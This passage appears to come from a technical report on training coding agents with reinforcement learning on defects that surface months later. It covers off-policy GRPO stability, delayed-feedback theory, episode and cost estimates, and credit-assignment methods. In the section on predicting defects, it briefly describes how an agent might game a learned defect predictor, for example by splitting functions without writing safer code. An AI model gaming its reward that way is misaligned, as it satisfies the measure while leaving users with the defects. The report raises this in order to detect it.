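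Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, traced a similar collapse to penalised answers. Repeated updates on the same old data can make a token in such an answer extremely unlikely, for example less than a ten-thousandth as likely as when the old model wrote it. The new model would then hardly ever reach the text after that token, but training with per-token ratios still updates the model on that text. Leaving out only the very unlikely tokens did not prevent the collapse, but leaving out the text after them did. By default, the paper's proposed method discards any penalised answer that contains such a token.

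That rule would work poorly for a defect reward because it could discard defective episodes, which provide 98% of the total squared advantage when the baseline is the average reward. The new model would be unlikely to repeat a discarded episode word for word, but the token that triggers the rule could be an unusual variable name unrelated to the fault. A long episode has many tokens that could trigger it.

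### How old the data can be before performance falls

Zheng and colleagues trained six models on math problems, using data that was either fresh (at most three updates old) or at least 256 updates old. They compared ordinary GRPO with their method, M2PO, which leaves out only the tokens with the most extreme ratios. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, fresh data | GRPO, old data | M2PO, old data |
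|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.0% | 30.4% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.7% | 40.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 46.7% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | 52.6% |

Training on old data lowered ordinary GRPO's scores by 2.6 to 10.6 points, and M2PO recovered nearly all of that loss or more than all of it. M2PO may also improve training on fresh data, so its results don't prove that the age of the data is harmless. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint, chosen on the benchmarks themselves, which makes runs that deteriorate later look better than they are.

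In other experiments, performance suffered at much shorter lags. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy fell for all three algorithms tested as the number of updates per batch of episodes rose from 4 to 16. In *GAC* (2026), at a lag of 16, existing methods scored four to five points below training on fresh data, and ordinary GRPO collapsed at 32. The paper's method, which monitors how closely successive gradients align, scored 53.7% at a lag of 16, against 53.8% with fresh data.

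Very short lags do almost no harm. *DORA* (2026) reports that a lag of up to three versions should lower the pass rate by at most 0.34 percentage points, because the model improved by only 0.113 points per step. At that rate, episodes 90 updates old would come from a model whose pass rate is about ten points lower.

The number of updates in a lag doesn't fully determine how far the model moves, because the size of each update matters too. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. They trained two small Llama models on mathematics problems and generated new data with the latest version every 8, 16 or 32 updates. The largest learning rate at which training remained stable fell roughly in inverse proportion to this interval. The model could therefore move about the same distance between rounds of data generation before training became unstable,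 whether it made many small updates or a few large ones.

With a defect reward, elapsed time therefore limits how far ordinary GRPO can safely move the model. It could also take a long time to discover that a run is unstable. With 32 updates between refreshes and a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, the Llama models collapsed after ten refreshes, and in the larger one the reward could rise for much of that time. If refreshes were 90 days apart, the collapse would come after about two and a half years. The limit varies between set-ups. In the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, GRPO lost accuracy at a lag of 256 but did not collapse.

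Tian and colleagues report the most encouraging result for delayed rewards. They made 4,096 updates using only four rounds of episodes, while the standard schedule would have needed 1,024. With a 90-day wait per round, the training would take one year instead of 252. On the four-round schedule, ordinary GRPO fell from 47.3% to 41.8% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it reached 48.0% with wider clipping and the rule for discarding penalised answers. The modified method matched or beat the standard schedule on four of five models and lost 2.1 points on the other. With a single round, which would fit into one 90-day wait, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 45.7%.

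Tian and colleagues also tested whether to train on a fixed set of old episodes in a few large batches or many small ones. The model reached 44.2% with 1,259 small-batch updates and 41.9% with 157 updates on batches eight times as large. A developer with one delivery of defect data should probably split it into many small updates, even though the model that produced the data becomes more outdated with each one.

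Both groups also tested their methods on competitive programming problems. A 7-billion-parameter coding model rose from 8.2% to 38.6% with four rounds, compared with 39.3% on the standard schedule. These problems have reliable tests, and an answer that is correct today will still be correct in 90 days. None of these experiments used a penalty that affects 2% of episodes. The four-round schedule also used 32,768 tasks per round, with several attempts at each.

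### Defect data from a retired model

After 90 days the developer may have replaced the model. According to Epoch AI (2026), a model stays at the top of its capability index for a median of about seven weeks. If defects surface at a constant rate with a median delay of 90 days, 31% of them appear within seven weeks. The index compares models from all developers, so one company may keep its own model in service longer. Still, much of the evidence about a model's defects would arrive after a better model was available.

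Whether that evidence is useful for training depends on how the successor relates to the old model. If the successor is a later version of the same model, most token probabilities will be similar. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* found that between 80% and 95% of tokens still counted as on-policy after up to 16 updates on the same episodes. A successor built from a new base model may phrase its reasoning differently, use other tools and split text into different tokens. The importance weights would then be useless over a long episode.

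Even with perfect weights, old episodes can only teach the successor about mistakes that it still makes. Suppose the retired model ignored time zones in 10% of tasks involving dates. If its successor does so in 8%, penalties for the old mistakes are still useful. If the successor does so in 0.1%, there is little left to correct. If the successor's typical mistake is mishandling the change to summer time, which the old model never got wrong, the old episodes contain no example of it, and no weighting can supply one.

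Importance weights also correct only for changes in the agent. The computer's responses cancel out of the ratio as long as the same action still produces the same response. If the retailer has since replaced its date library, the old episodes come from an environment that no longer exists. The finding that a particular comparison lost addresses stays useful longer than the episode that produced it, because it remains true whoever writes the comparison next. A developer can use that finding to write a test or train a defect predictor without importance weights.

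### One attempt per request

GRPO can't calculate its baseline from deployment data because a project normally merges only one change per request. The developer could use the average reward over all tasks instead, but that would overrate episodes on easy tasks and underrate those on hard ones.

The reward variance has two parts. If task $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of the outcome,

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)] + \mathrm{Var}(p_i).$$

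Using a separate baseline for each task removes the variance between tasks, which can be large for test rewards. If half of all tasks have a 90% pass rate and half have 10%, the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from differences between tasks. Using one baseline for all tasks then makes the noise scale 2.8 times as high as it would be with separate baselines.

Having only one attempt per task increases the noise scale much less when defects are rare. If a fifth of tasks have a 10% defect rate and the rest have none, the total variance is 0.0196 and only 0.0016 of it comes from differences between tasks, so having one attempt raises the noise scale by 9%. The noise scale would double only if defects were concentrated in a few very risky tasks, such as 4% of tasks with a defect rate of about 50%. Variation in task difficulty is therefore a bigger problem for a developer who trains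 on test results from single attempts, or who adds the test and defect rewards together.

A critic can remove these differences by predicting the reward for each task. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training a coding agent, using the same form of clipping: a critic with one attempt at each of 128 tasks per batch, and GRPO with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. The model solved 23.0% of SWE-bench Verified before training, 27.0% after GRPO and 29.8% after single-attempt training with the critic. In the paper's ablations, a simpler alternative to the critic, the average of the last eight rewards for the same task, performed far worse. That average would also be hard to use with a deployed agent, because requests seldom repeat exactly.

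The critic has to learn from rewards too. Hou and colleagues updated theirs twice for every update of the agent and found that extensive training beforehand was essential. *Li²SAO* (2026) attributes the slow start that occurs without this stage to the untrained critic. Its method begins with group comparisons and later switches to single attempts, but deployment data doesn't allow group comparisons. Wei and colleagues trained their terminal critic in advance on 16,000 episodes. In the running example, 8,000 of these would pass their tests and about 160 would have a latent defect, so the critic would have few examples of defects to learn from, and those would arrive three months late.

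### What theory proves about delayed feedback

Theorists have studied delay mostly in *bandit* problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the chosen option's reward. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) showed that when each option's rewards follow a fixed distribution, delay adds a term to the regret (the total reward lost) but doesn't multiply it.

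Suppose an agent ships 1,000 test-passing changes a day and alternates between two fixed ways of working, with defect rates of 2% and 1%. Telling them apart takes about 2,300 changes of each kind, or five days of work. If each outcome arrives after 90 days, the comparison finishes on day 95 instead of day 5. During those extra 90 days, the agent ships another 90,000 changes, half of them in the worse way, which causes about 450 avoidable defects. The delay adds only 90 days in total because the waiting periods overlap.

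*Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) proves a regret bound of this form for options described by $n$ features:

$$\text{regret} \le C\,\Big(D + \sqrt{n\,T\,\log (K\,T)}\Big),$$

where $C$ is a constant, $T$ the number of choices, $K$ the number of options and $D$ the largest average delay of any option, counted in choices. *Efficient Optimal Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2011) had already found an additive cost for a fixed delay when the best option depends on the situation. An additive term can still be large, since at 1,000 changes a day a 90-day delay is 90,000 choices.

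The 49-year calculation multiplies the delay by 200 because on-policy training can't test its options in parallel. Each update creates a new policy, and the developer can't collect that policy's episodes until the previous results are in. The bandit learner has a fixed list of options, so it can test all of them during the delay. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be to deploy several fixed versions at once and keep the best.

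Delay is also more expensive when rewards can change arbitrarily over time. *Misalignment, Learning, and Ranking* (2024) uses a method from Joulani and colleagues to bound the regret in that case by

$$(\tau_{\max}+1)\;\mathrm{Regret}\left(\frac{T}{\tau_{\max}+1}\right),$$

where $\tau_{\max}$ is the longest delay and $\mathrm{Regret}$ is the bound without delay. If that bound grows with the square root of $T$, the delay multiplies it by $\sqrt{\tau_{\max}+1}$. With one choice a day and a 90-day delay, the factor is 9.5. A project with changing libraries and customers lies somewhere between fixed and arbitrary rewards.

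The additive results also assume that the outcomes arrive and that each can be matched to the choice that led to it. *Delayed Feedback in Generalised Linear Bandits Revisited* (2022) requires the expected delay to be finite, which fails if some defects are never discovered. The bound in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* requires delays that don't depend on whether the outcome was good or bad. Under that condition the learner can ignore slow outcomes, which raises the bound by a factor of about 1.4 if half of the outcomes arrive in time. Defects violate the condition because only bad outcomes produce reports.

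Some bandit methods relax these assumptions but need other information. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (2017) studies rewards that arrive with no record of which choice earned them, and its bounds for unbounded delays use known limits on the delay's mean and variance. *Adversarial Bandits with Multi-User Delayed Feedback* (2023) describes earlier work on partly observed feedback that assumes a known delay distribution. Knowing how long defects take to surface would help the developer estimate the chance that a change with no reported defect is defective. If 2% of changes are defective and half of the defects surface within 90 days, a change with no reported defect by then has about a 1% chance of being defective. If only a tenth of defects surface by then, as might happen with security faults, the chance is 1.8%.

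## How many episodes and how much money it would take

None of the training reports and forecasts discussed below estimates the cost of training a coding agent on defects that surface months later. A rough estimate can start from a published run on test rewards and scale up its batch size:

$$\text{cost} = \text{updates} \times \text{batch size} \times (\text{rarity} \times \text{label noise} \times \text{horizon}) \times \text{cost per episode}.$$

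The three factors in brackets multiply the batch size because the batch needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the noise scale. The factors depend on the running example's assumptions, so the result is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### From 102,400 episodes to 5.4 million

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a suitable starting point. Together AI and the Agentica team trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, using only reinforcement learning with a reward for passing tests. Each update used eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, or 512 episodes, so 200 updates took 102,400 episodes. Over those updates, the model's first-try score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42%. Golubev and colleagues ran 3,000 attempts per iteration in their first stage and 1,000 in their second, over more than 100 iterations, so they used at least 100,000 episodes.

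In the running example, a defect rate of 2% multiplies the noise scale by 12.8 relative to a test reward with a 50% pass rate. A record that misses half of the defects and blames 1% of clean changes multiplies it by another 4.1. The horizon factor is 1, because both rewards apply a single score to the same decisions. The defect reward then needs

$$200 \times 512 \times 12.8 \times 4.1 \approx 5.4 \text{ million episodes}.$$

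Keeping the number of updates at 200 assumes that the two runs need improvements of about the same size. This is roughly true in log-odds, where raising the solved share from 23% to 42% is a change of 0.89 and lowering the defect rate from 2% to 1% is a change of 0.70.

The 5.4 million includes only changes that pass their tests. Since the agent passes half the time, it needs 10.8 million attempts. The factors also grow as defects become rarer, raising their product from 53 at the start to 156 when the defect rate reaches 1%. If the log-odds change steadily, the product averages about 94, so keeping the same accuracy throughout the run would take 9.6 million test-passing changes, or 19 million attempts.

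But if as many defects surface after 90 days as before, the true defect rate is 4% and the product at the start falls from 53 to 20. The run would then need about 2.1 million test-passing changes.

### Low and high cases

The low and high cases change the defect rate and both kinds of label error together. All three cases keep the factors at their starting values. The last row uses a price of 18 cents per attempt, which the costs of published runs support.

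| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect rate | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Missed share | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| False-blame rate | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| Rarity factor | 5.3 | 13 | 25 |
| Label-noise factor | 1.4 | 4.1 | 124 |
| Test-passing changes | 730,000 | 5.4 million | 320 million |
| Attempts | 1.5 million | 10.8 million | 640 million |
| Computing cost | \$0.26 million | \$1.9 million | \$115 million |

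The high case costs more than 400 times as much as the low one, mostly because of label noise. At these error rates, 95% of the changes recorded as causing defects are clean.

Changing one input at a time shows which matters most. The last two columns give multiples of the number of episodes needed with the test reward. In the central case, the multiple is 53.

| Input | Range | At the favourable end | At the unfavourable end |
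|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the log-odds gradient, relative to the test reward's | 2 to 0.5 | 13 | 210 |
| Defect rate | 5% to 1% | 15 | 156 |
| False-blame rate | 0% to 5% | 26 | 178 |
| Missed share | 25% to 75% | 29 | 165 |

The gradient length, which the central case assumes is equal for the two rewards, has the largest effect. It also has the least evidence behind it, since the range of 2 to 0.5 is a guess. The ranking of inputs by effect depends on how wide a range each input is given.

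A developer could measure the other three inputs, at least roughly. Of these, the defect rate matters most, especially if the developer cares only about serious defects. At a rate of 0.1%, with the central case's label errors, the multiple is about 10,800, which means 1.1 billion test-passing changes. With perfect labels, the number of changes would fall to 26 million, because the record would no longer contain about ten false defect labels for every real defect, or twenty for every defect correctly labeled.

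### Why the factors don't multiply cleanly

Label noise multiplies the noise scale by 4 for ordinary defects, at a rate of 2%, but by 43 for serious defects, at a rate of 0.1%. A developer who combined the rarity factor for serious defects with the label-noise factor for ordinary ones would therefore underestimate the cost tenfold.

False blame and a long horizon can also be the same problem. Suppose the developer penalises the agent for any recorded defect in a module that ten later changes also touch. The earlier calculation gave a horizon factor of 11 for a similar penalty. If the record still misses half of all defects, the correct multiple is about 300. Multiplying 11 by 53 gives about 580, which is too high because it includes tracing errors, and this developer no longer traces defects to individual changes.

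The number of updates also depends on the batch size. Suppose the test reward's noise scale was 512, the same as the batch size. A noise-free run would then have needed 100 updates, and the defect reward's noise scale would be about 27,000.

- With batches of 512, the defect run would need about 5,400 updates but only 2.7 million test-passing changes.
- With batches of 27,000, it would need 200 updates and 5.4 million changes.
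- With batches of 270,000, it would need 110 updates and 30 million changes.

If the developer has to wait for defects to surface before every update, they will want as few updates as possible. This can make the run several times larger, even though delay does not appear in the cost formula.

### What an episode costs in published runs

In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) put the DeepSWE run at 9,180 hours on H100 GPUs, or \$18,360 at \$2 per hour. Over 102,400 episodes, that averages 5.4 minutes of GPU time, or 18 cents, per episode. They put another 32-billion-parameter coding agent, which reached 39.4% on SWE-bench Verified, at 4,601 H100-hours, or \$9,202. Smaller models need less GPU time. The 9-billion-parameter runs in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* took between 168 and 401 GPU-hours for 10,240 episodes, or about 1 to 2.5 minutes per episode, on a newer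 AMD chip.

Token prices give a similar figure. Shen and colleagues examined 100 recorded attempts by a coding agent and adjusted them to a context of 32,000 tokens. In a typical attempt, the agent called the model 35 times and wrote only 7,700 tokens, but each call included the whole conversation so far, so the model reread about 749,000 tokens. Generating an attempt and training on it cost 9 cents with the cheapest model they priced and 52 cents with Claude Sonnet 3.7, including the cost of writing the task. These were examples for supervised training, in which a model imitates finished attempts, but the agent's work is much the same.

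If every turn adds the same amount of text, rereading grows with the square of the number of turns. In *SkyRL-Agent* (2025), the average attempt grew from 18 to 25 turns during training, which would nearly double the rereading. A defect reward might lengthen attempts further, since one way to avoid defects is to check more of the surrounding code.

A larger model would also raise the price. *CUA-Gym* (2026) reports that training agents to operate a computer through its screen for 1,000 updates took about 23,040 GPU-hours with a 35-billion-parameter model and 61,440 with a 397-billion-parameter one. Most of the computing time went to running the attempts, and the GPUs that updated the model spent much of their time waiting. The same ratio between model sizes would raise the central estimate from \$1.9 million to about \$5 million.

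The GPU bill excludes the computers that run the code, but these cost little by comparison. Golubev and colleagues requested half a processor core and 2 GiB of memory for each agent. If an attempt takes 20 minutes, 10.8 million attempts use 1.8 million core-hours, which cost \$90,000 at an assumed 5 cents per core-hour.

Building the tasks can cost more than running the model. For *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) spent \$891,000 on 45,320 environments, or about \$20 each. Each environment contains a project, its dependencies and a script that checks the result. They spent another \$576,000 on running attempts and selecting useful ones. The DeepSWE run used 4,500 tasks about 23 times each. At that rate of reuse, 10.8 million attempts would need about 470,000 environments, costing \$9.3 million. The developer could instead use the existing 45,320 environments about 240 times each,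 but the agent might then learn the answers to those tasks instead of more careful habits.

This affects which model the developer should train. Hilton and colleagues write the total cost as proportional to

$$(N + N_e)\,E,$$

where $N$ is the size of the model, $E$ the number of interactions and $N_e$ the size of a model that would cost as much to run as the environment does. They conclude that training a model much cheaper than its environment is usually inefficient, because a larger model learns from fewer interactions. With 23 uses per environment, each attempt carries about 86 cents of environment cost, against 18 cents for the model. A defect run on newly built tasks would therefore favour a model larger than 32 billion parameters. The saving has limits, though. In one of their video games, they estimated that even an infinitely wide network would need about half as many interactions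 as their largest one. Their analysis also covers models trained from scratch, which may gain more from size than a pretrained one.

Better labels would probably save money. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, checking a training task with language models cost at least \$1.30. If a check at that price could clear every wrongly blamed change, the central case would need 2.6 million test-passing changes instead of 5.4 million. About 52,000 of those would be blamed for defects and need checking. The checks would cost \$68,000 and save nearly \$1 million in computing. Real checks would miss some errors, but they could miss many and still save more than they cost.

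Researchers often compare training methods on much smaller budgets. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) allowed 48 H100-hours for each version of a coding agent in its smaller experiments. At 5.4 minutes per episode, that is enough for about 540 episodes. About 270 of them would pass their tests, and about five of those would contain a latent defect, which is too few to distinguish a good defect reward from a useless one.

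### Wider estimates of what reinforcement learning costs

Some researchers expect long tasks to be far more expensive than these factors suggest. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors framework (2020) forecasts how much computing power it would take to train an AI system that transforms the economy. It assumes that the training data needed is proportional to the effective horizon length, which is roughly the amount of experience a model needs before feedback shows whether a change to it helped. If the calendar delay were the horizon, going from a 20-minute attempt to a 90-day wait would multiply the data by about 6,500, and the defect run would need over 660 million episodes before any allowance for rarity or label noise.

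That reading is wrong for a single scored change, because the agent makes no further decisions while it waits. As in the digit task of Hilton and colleagues, the extra noise comes from other events that affect the reward, not from the length of the wait. The horizon factor is therefore 1 for a correctly traced defect and about 11 for a module with ten later changes.

Hilton and colleagues found that using computing power efficiently required training a model of a given size about 2,000 times as long on the video game Dota 2 as on the digit task with the shortest horizon. They consider horizon length a plausible cause, but the two tasks differ in many other ways.

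Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) compares training methods by how much information they provide. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and each token provides up to 16 bits early in training and about 3 bits later. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most 1 bit per episode. Since an episode can run from 10,000 to a million tokens, Ord concludes that reinforcement learning provides a thousand to a million times less information for the same computation.

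A defect reward is near the worse end of that range even when episodes are short. With a 2% defect rate, a label that is always correct provides 0.14 bits per change. The label errors in the central case reduce this to 0.04 bits. If the agent writes 7,700 tokens per attempt and needs two attempts per test-passing change, training gets one bit for every 375,000 tokens written, about a millionth of the rate in late pretraining. Ord notes in a footnote that the same shortage of information could hamper training for reliability above 99%, which many practical uses require.

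These bit counts also provide a check on the main estimate of 5.4 million test-passing changes. The DeepSWE run provided at most 102,400 bits. A defect reward would need 2.5 million test-passing changes to provide as many, about half the main estimate. That is as close as one could expect, since a policy gradient doesn't use all the information in a rare outcome.

Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that additional training also brings poor returns. His main evidence is a chart from OpenAI's launch of o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training compute. Longer reasoning achieves the same gain with 100 times as much compute per question.

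If defects followed the same trend in log-odds, halving the defect rate would take about ten times as much reinforcement learning as the model had already received. That would be cheap for a model that had received little reinforcement learning, but Ord estimates that once a developer spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training compute by 5.5. Tripling the amount of thinking on each request would bring a similar improvement, but the developer would pay for it every time somebody used the agent.

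Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence for Ord's slope is thin, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 chart and Ord had few data points. It also cites a study in which a better algorithm more than doubled GRPO's slope, though at a much smaller scale. With twice the slope, halving the defect rate would take about three times the existing amount of reinforcement learning, instead of ten times.

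Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. If the central case's cost per episode fell as quickly, \$1.9 million would become \$200,000 to \$400,000 within a year. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate this trend, because small models that imitate larger ones often do especially well on them. The cost of fixing a rare fault in unfamiliar code may fall more slowly. Cheaper tokens also wouldn't reduce the number of defects the developer has to observe.

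Another objection to Ord's argument is that some bits are more useful than others. Most of the information in pretraining concerns the exact wording of text, which has little to do with whether a patch works. A reward concerns only the outcome the developer wants. Ord accepts that this could weaken his argument. In the DeepSWE run, for example, rewards containing at most 13 kilobytes of information nearly doubled the model's score. A few bits can be enough when the model can already produce the right behaviour and only needs to do so more often.

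Many latent defects probably fit that description. A model that sometimes reads a function's callers already knows how to do it, so training only has to make it do so more reliably. The retailer's time-zone mistake is similar, because models have seen plenty of correct date handling in pretraining. But if a change fails because of an undocumented rule in one company's database, the model has to learn a new fact, and a penalty gives it very little information about that fact. The argument also assumes that the reward measures the right thing, but in the central case about half of the penalized changes had nothing wrong with them.

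### Simulated episodes and deployed episodes

All of these costs assume that the developer pays for the agent's attempts, as it does for *simulated* episodes, which run in sandboxes solely for training. At 5.4 minutes each, the central case's 10.8 million attempts take 970,000 GPU-hours. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs, the size Ord gives for the data centre that trained xAI's Grok 4, could finish the work in about five hours if its GPUs ran as fast as H100s and nothing else delayed them. A leading developer could easily afford this, but nobody uses the code in a sandbox, so a latent defect stays hidden unless the developer builds something that exposes it.

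*Deployed* episodes are attempts that customers request for their own work. Customers have already paid for the computation, and their use of the code exposes the defects, but the developer still has to pay for training on the results. Shen and colleagues put the training share of their costs at 5.6 cents per attempt, which comes to \$300,000 for 5.4 million shipped changes. At the starting rate, those changes would contain about 108,000 latent defects, which customers would suffer whether or not the developer learned from them.

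How long it takes to collect enough changes depends on how many the agent ships. The volumes below are assumptions.

| Shipped changes per day | Time to collect one batch of 27,000 | Time to collect 5.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27 days | 15 years |
| 10,000 | 2.7 days | 18 months |
| 100,000 | 6.5 hours | 54 days |

A change is useful only if the developer can see its later history. If one customer in ten allows the developer to connect later repairs to the agent's changes, a provider that ships 100,000 changes a day has about 10,000 usable ones, as in the middle row. Even at 100,000 usable changes a day, the high case takes nearly nine years, and serious defects at a rate of 0.1% take 30 years.

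In the central case, a large provider could collect the changes for all 200 updates in less than two months. But on-policy training would still take about 49 years, because each batch is followed by a 90-day wait. Having ten times as many customers would shorten each round by only about six hours.

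## Ways to teach the same lesson with fewer episodes

In the central case, training on a defect reward takes 53 times as many episodes as training on a test reward, and on-policy training has to wait 90 days before each update. Most of the 5.4 million changes average out noise around a few simple facts, such as that date comparisons should respect time zones. A developer can try to supply those facts sooner, or in a form a model learns from faster. Most ways of doing this replace the real outcome with a substitute, so the agent learns whatever the substitute rewards.

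### Predicting the outcome before it arrives

The steps an agent has taken so far often indicate whether its attempt will succeed. An agent that has reproduced a bug and found the responsible module is more likely to succeed than one that has edited files without running anything. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) turned such signs into a reward called Contextual Early Reward (CER).

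Before training, a strong language model compares earlier attempts at each task that passed the tests with attempts that failed, and writes a list of criteria. One criterion might be whether the agent checked for regressions after editing. During training, every attempt stops after 40 turns, and a judge model scores it on each criterion. The reward is the weighted average

$$s(h) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, r_k(h)}{\sum_k w_k},$$

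where $h$ is the attempt so far, $r_k$ its score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ the weight of that criterion. The developer then subtracts the group's average score, much as in GRPO. The judge therefore doesn't need to know an attempt's true chance of success, because adding the same amount to every score in a group changes nothing.

A 9-billion-parameter model solved 44.5% of its test tasks before training, 49.7% after training on complete attempts with test rewards, and 51.6% after training with CER. After 384 steps, CER had used 52.7% fewer tokens for the agent and the judge combined. Attempts averaged 37 turns instead of 60, and the developer had to replace 9.9% of groups for lack of a signal, compared with 34.3%.

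The reduction in tokens is more convincing than the 1.9-point gain. The 95% intervals around the scores are about one point either way and cover only repeated tests of the same trained models, so another training run might reverse the order. But the token count leaves out the earlier attempts and the work of writing the criteria, which is worthwhile only if the developer reuses the tasks.

When one attempt passed the tests and another failed, CER ranked the passing one higher only 60.9% of the time. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, since two attempts that look equally good at turn 40 can end differently. The rest may come from the judge's mistakes or from good habits that the tests don't reward.

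CER predicts a test result that the developer could have had within the hour. A model that predicted latent defects would save far more time, because the developer would wait for outcomes once, before training, instead of before every update. It could also reduce the noise caused by defects being rare. In the earlier example, where one trap in five causes a defect, penalising every trap cut the noise scale to between a fifth and a sixth of its original value. A predictor that recognised traps would have the same effect.

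Training such a predictor on a repository's history is harder than writing criteria for CER:

- The history usually contains one attempt per task, so the predictor can't compare a sound change with a faulty one for the same request. It may learn which tasks are risky instead of which code is. If the agent makes several sandbox attempts at each task, subtracting the group's average removes errors that affect all of them equally, but not errors about the code.
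- The labels have to be old. Classifiers that Falessi and colleagues trained on early labels lost about 90% of their recall.
- Defects are scarce, and in the central case about half of the changes recorded as defective are clean.
- The predictor has to see changes by the agent in training, because agents and people may make different mistakes. CER's agreement with the tests moved between 54% and 70% during training, and Yao and colleagues attribute part of its unreliability to the agent's changing behaviour.
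- It needs the finished change, so stopping after 40 turns would no longer save tokens.

The agent would also learn to avoid whatever the predictor associates with defects. If past defects clustered in long functions, the agent might split its functions without writing safer code. The developer could detect this by continuing to collect real defect reports and checking whether the actual defect rate falls along with the predicted one.

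### Giving each step its own share of the blame

A penalty on the retailer's episode falls equally on the faulty comparison and on hundreds of harmless steps. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, proposed *return decomposition*, which divides the final reward among the steps. It works like this:

1. Collect finished episodes and their final rewards.
2. Train a second network to predict the final reward from the states and actions so far. Call its prediction after step $t$ $g_t$, and its prediction from the request alone $g_0$.
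3. Give each step the change that it made to the prediction, $r_t = g_t - g_{t-1}$.
4. Give the end of the episode whatever the network failed to predict, $R - g_T$, where $R$ is the actual reward and $T$ the last step. The rewards then add up to $R - g_0$, the actual reward minus a baseline.
5. Update the agent, multiplying each action's log-probability gradient by that action's own reward instead of the episode's total.
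6. Run new episodes with the updated agent, retrain the network on them and repeat.

Suppose the network predicts −0.02 from the retailer's request, and the prediction doesn't change after the agent opens the relevant files. It falls to −0.10 when the agent rewrites the comparison without time zones, then rises to −0.08 after a successful trial on old records. Opening the files therefore gets a credit of 0, the rewrite −0.08 and the trial +0.02. The end of the episode gets the remainder, which is −0.92 if the addresses are later lost and +0.08 if nothing breaks. The remainder averages zero if such a change does have an 8% chance of causing a defect, as the network predicts. The developer can then leave it out of the updates for earlier steps, which removes most of the noise.

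Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that dividing up the reward in any way that preserves each episode's total leaves the best policy unchanged. But an update that uses only a step's own reward is unbiased only if that reward equals, on average, the true change in the expected outcome. If the network fails to detect the risk in the date comparison, the penalty is assigned to a later step or to the end of the episode, and the update for the comparison is biased.

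The toy agent shows how much a developer could gain from return decomposition. With 300 yes-or-no choices per episode, its defect reward has a noise scale of about 102,000. A statistician could find the harmful choice with about 7,200 correctly labelled episodes by comparing the defect rates for every choice. The prediction network is designed to use the data in the same way, although real code doesn't consist of 300 repeated choices. The network still needs labelled defects, so return decomposition can't solve the problems of rare defects, late labels or false blame. Return decomposition would also help with a test reward, which has the same horizon.

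On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned much faster than standard methods. It also improved PPO's scores on Atari video games, most clearly where rewards came late. Neither setting involved writing text. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes later variants that skip the running prediction. One fits a reward for each step so that the sum matches the final score, and another gives every step an equal share of that score.

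Language agents rarely repeat a step word for word, which makes it hard to learn what any one step is worth. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, handled this by grouping steps by meaning. An embedding model turns each step into a list of numbers, so that similar steps lie close together. The method then compares where all steps lie with where the steps from *successful* attempts lie, and gives a step a higher score the more it resembles the successful ones. The final advantage combines this score with GRPO's usual one:

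$$A = \frac{A_{\text{episode}} + \omega\,A_{\text{step}}}{1+\omega},$$

where $\omega$ sets the weight of the step score. A 7-billion-parameter model that answered questions with a search tool averaged 39.5% after GRPO, 40.5% after PPO and about 44% with this method, over three training runs each. The extra computation added less than 1% to the time per update.

Sharing evidence among similar steps makes the estimate vary less, but the researchers acknowledge that it also adds bias. The bias could be severe for latent defects. A date comparison that respects time zones may differ by a single argument from one that ignores them, and an embedding model would probably place the two close together. Rarity is another difficulty, because with 98% of changes clean, steps from clean changes are distributed almost exactly like all steps. The developer would therefore have to use the defective changes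 as the reference and would have few of them.

Sometimes an engineer has already found the faulty step, so nobody has to estimate which one it was. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to use that knowledge, called targeted textual feedback. Suppose the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, receives an error and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The final reward barely reflects the mistake. Cursor inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools, just before the faulty turn and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for the next tokens. It then trains the model *without* the hint to match those probabilities, for that turn only. The ordinary reward still applies to the whole episode.

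For the retailer, the hint could be "records may come from different time zones". One diagnosed defect would then provide a target for every token in the comparison, far more information than a single reward of −1. The method also suits late reports, because the developer can give the current model the old context and compare its answers with and without the hint. The update needs no importance weights, although the current model may rarely reach that context.

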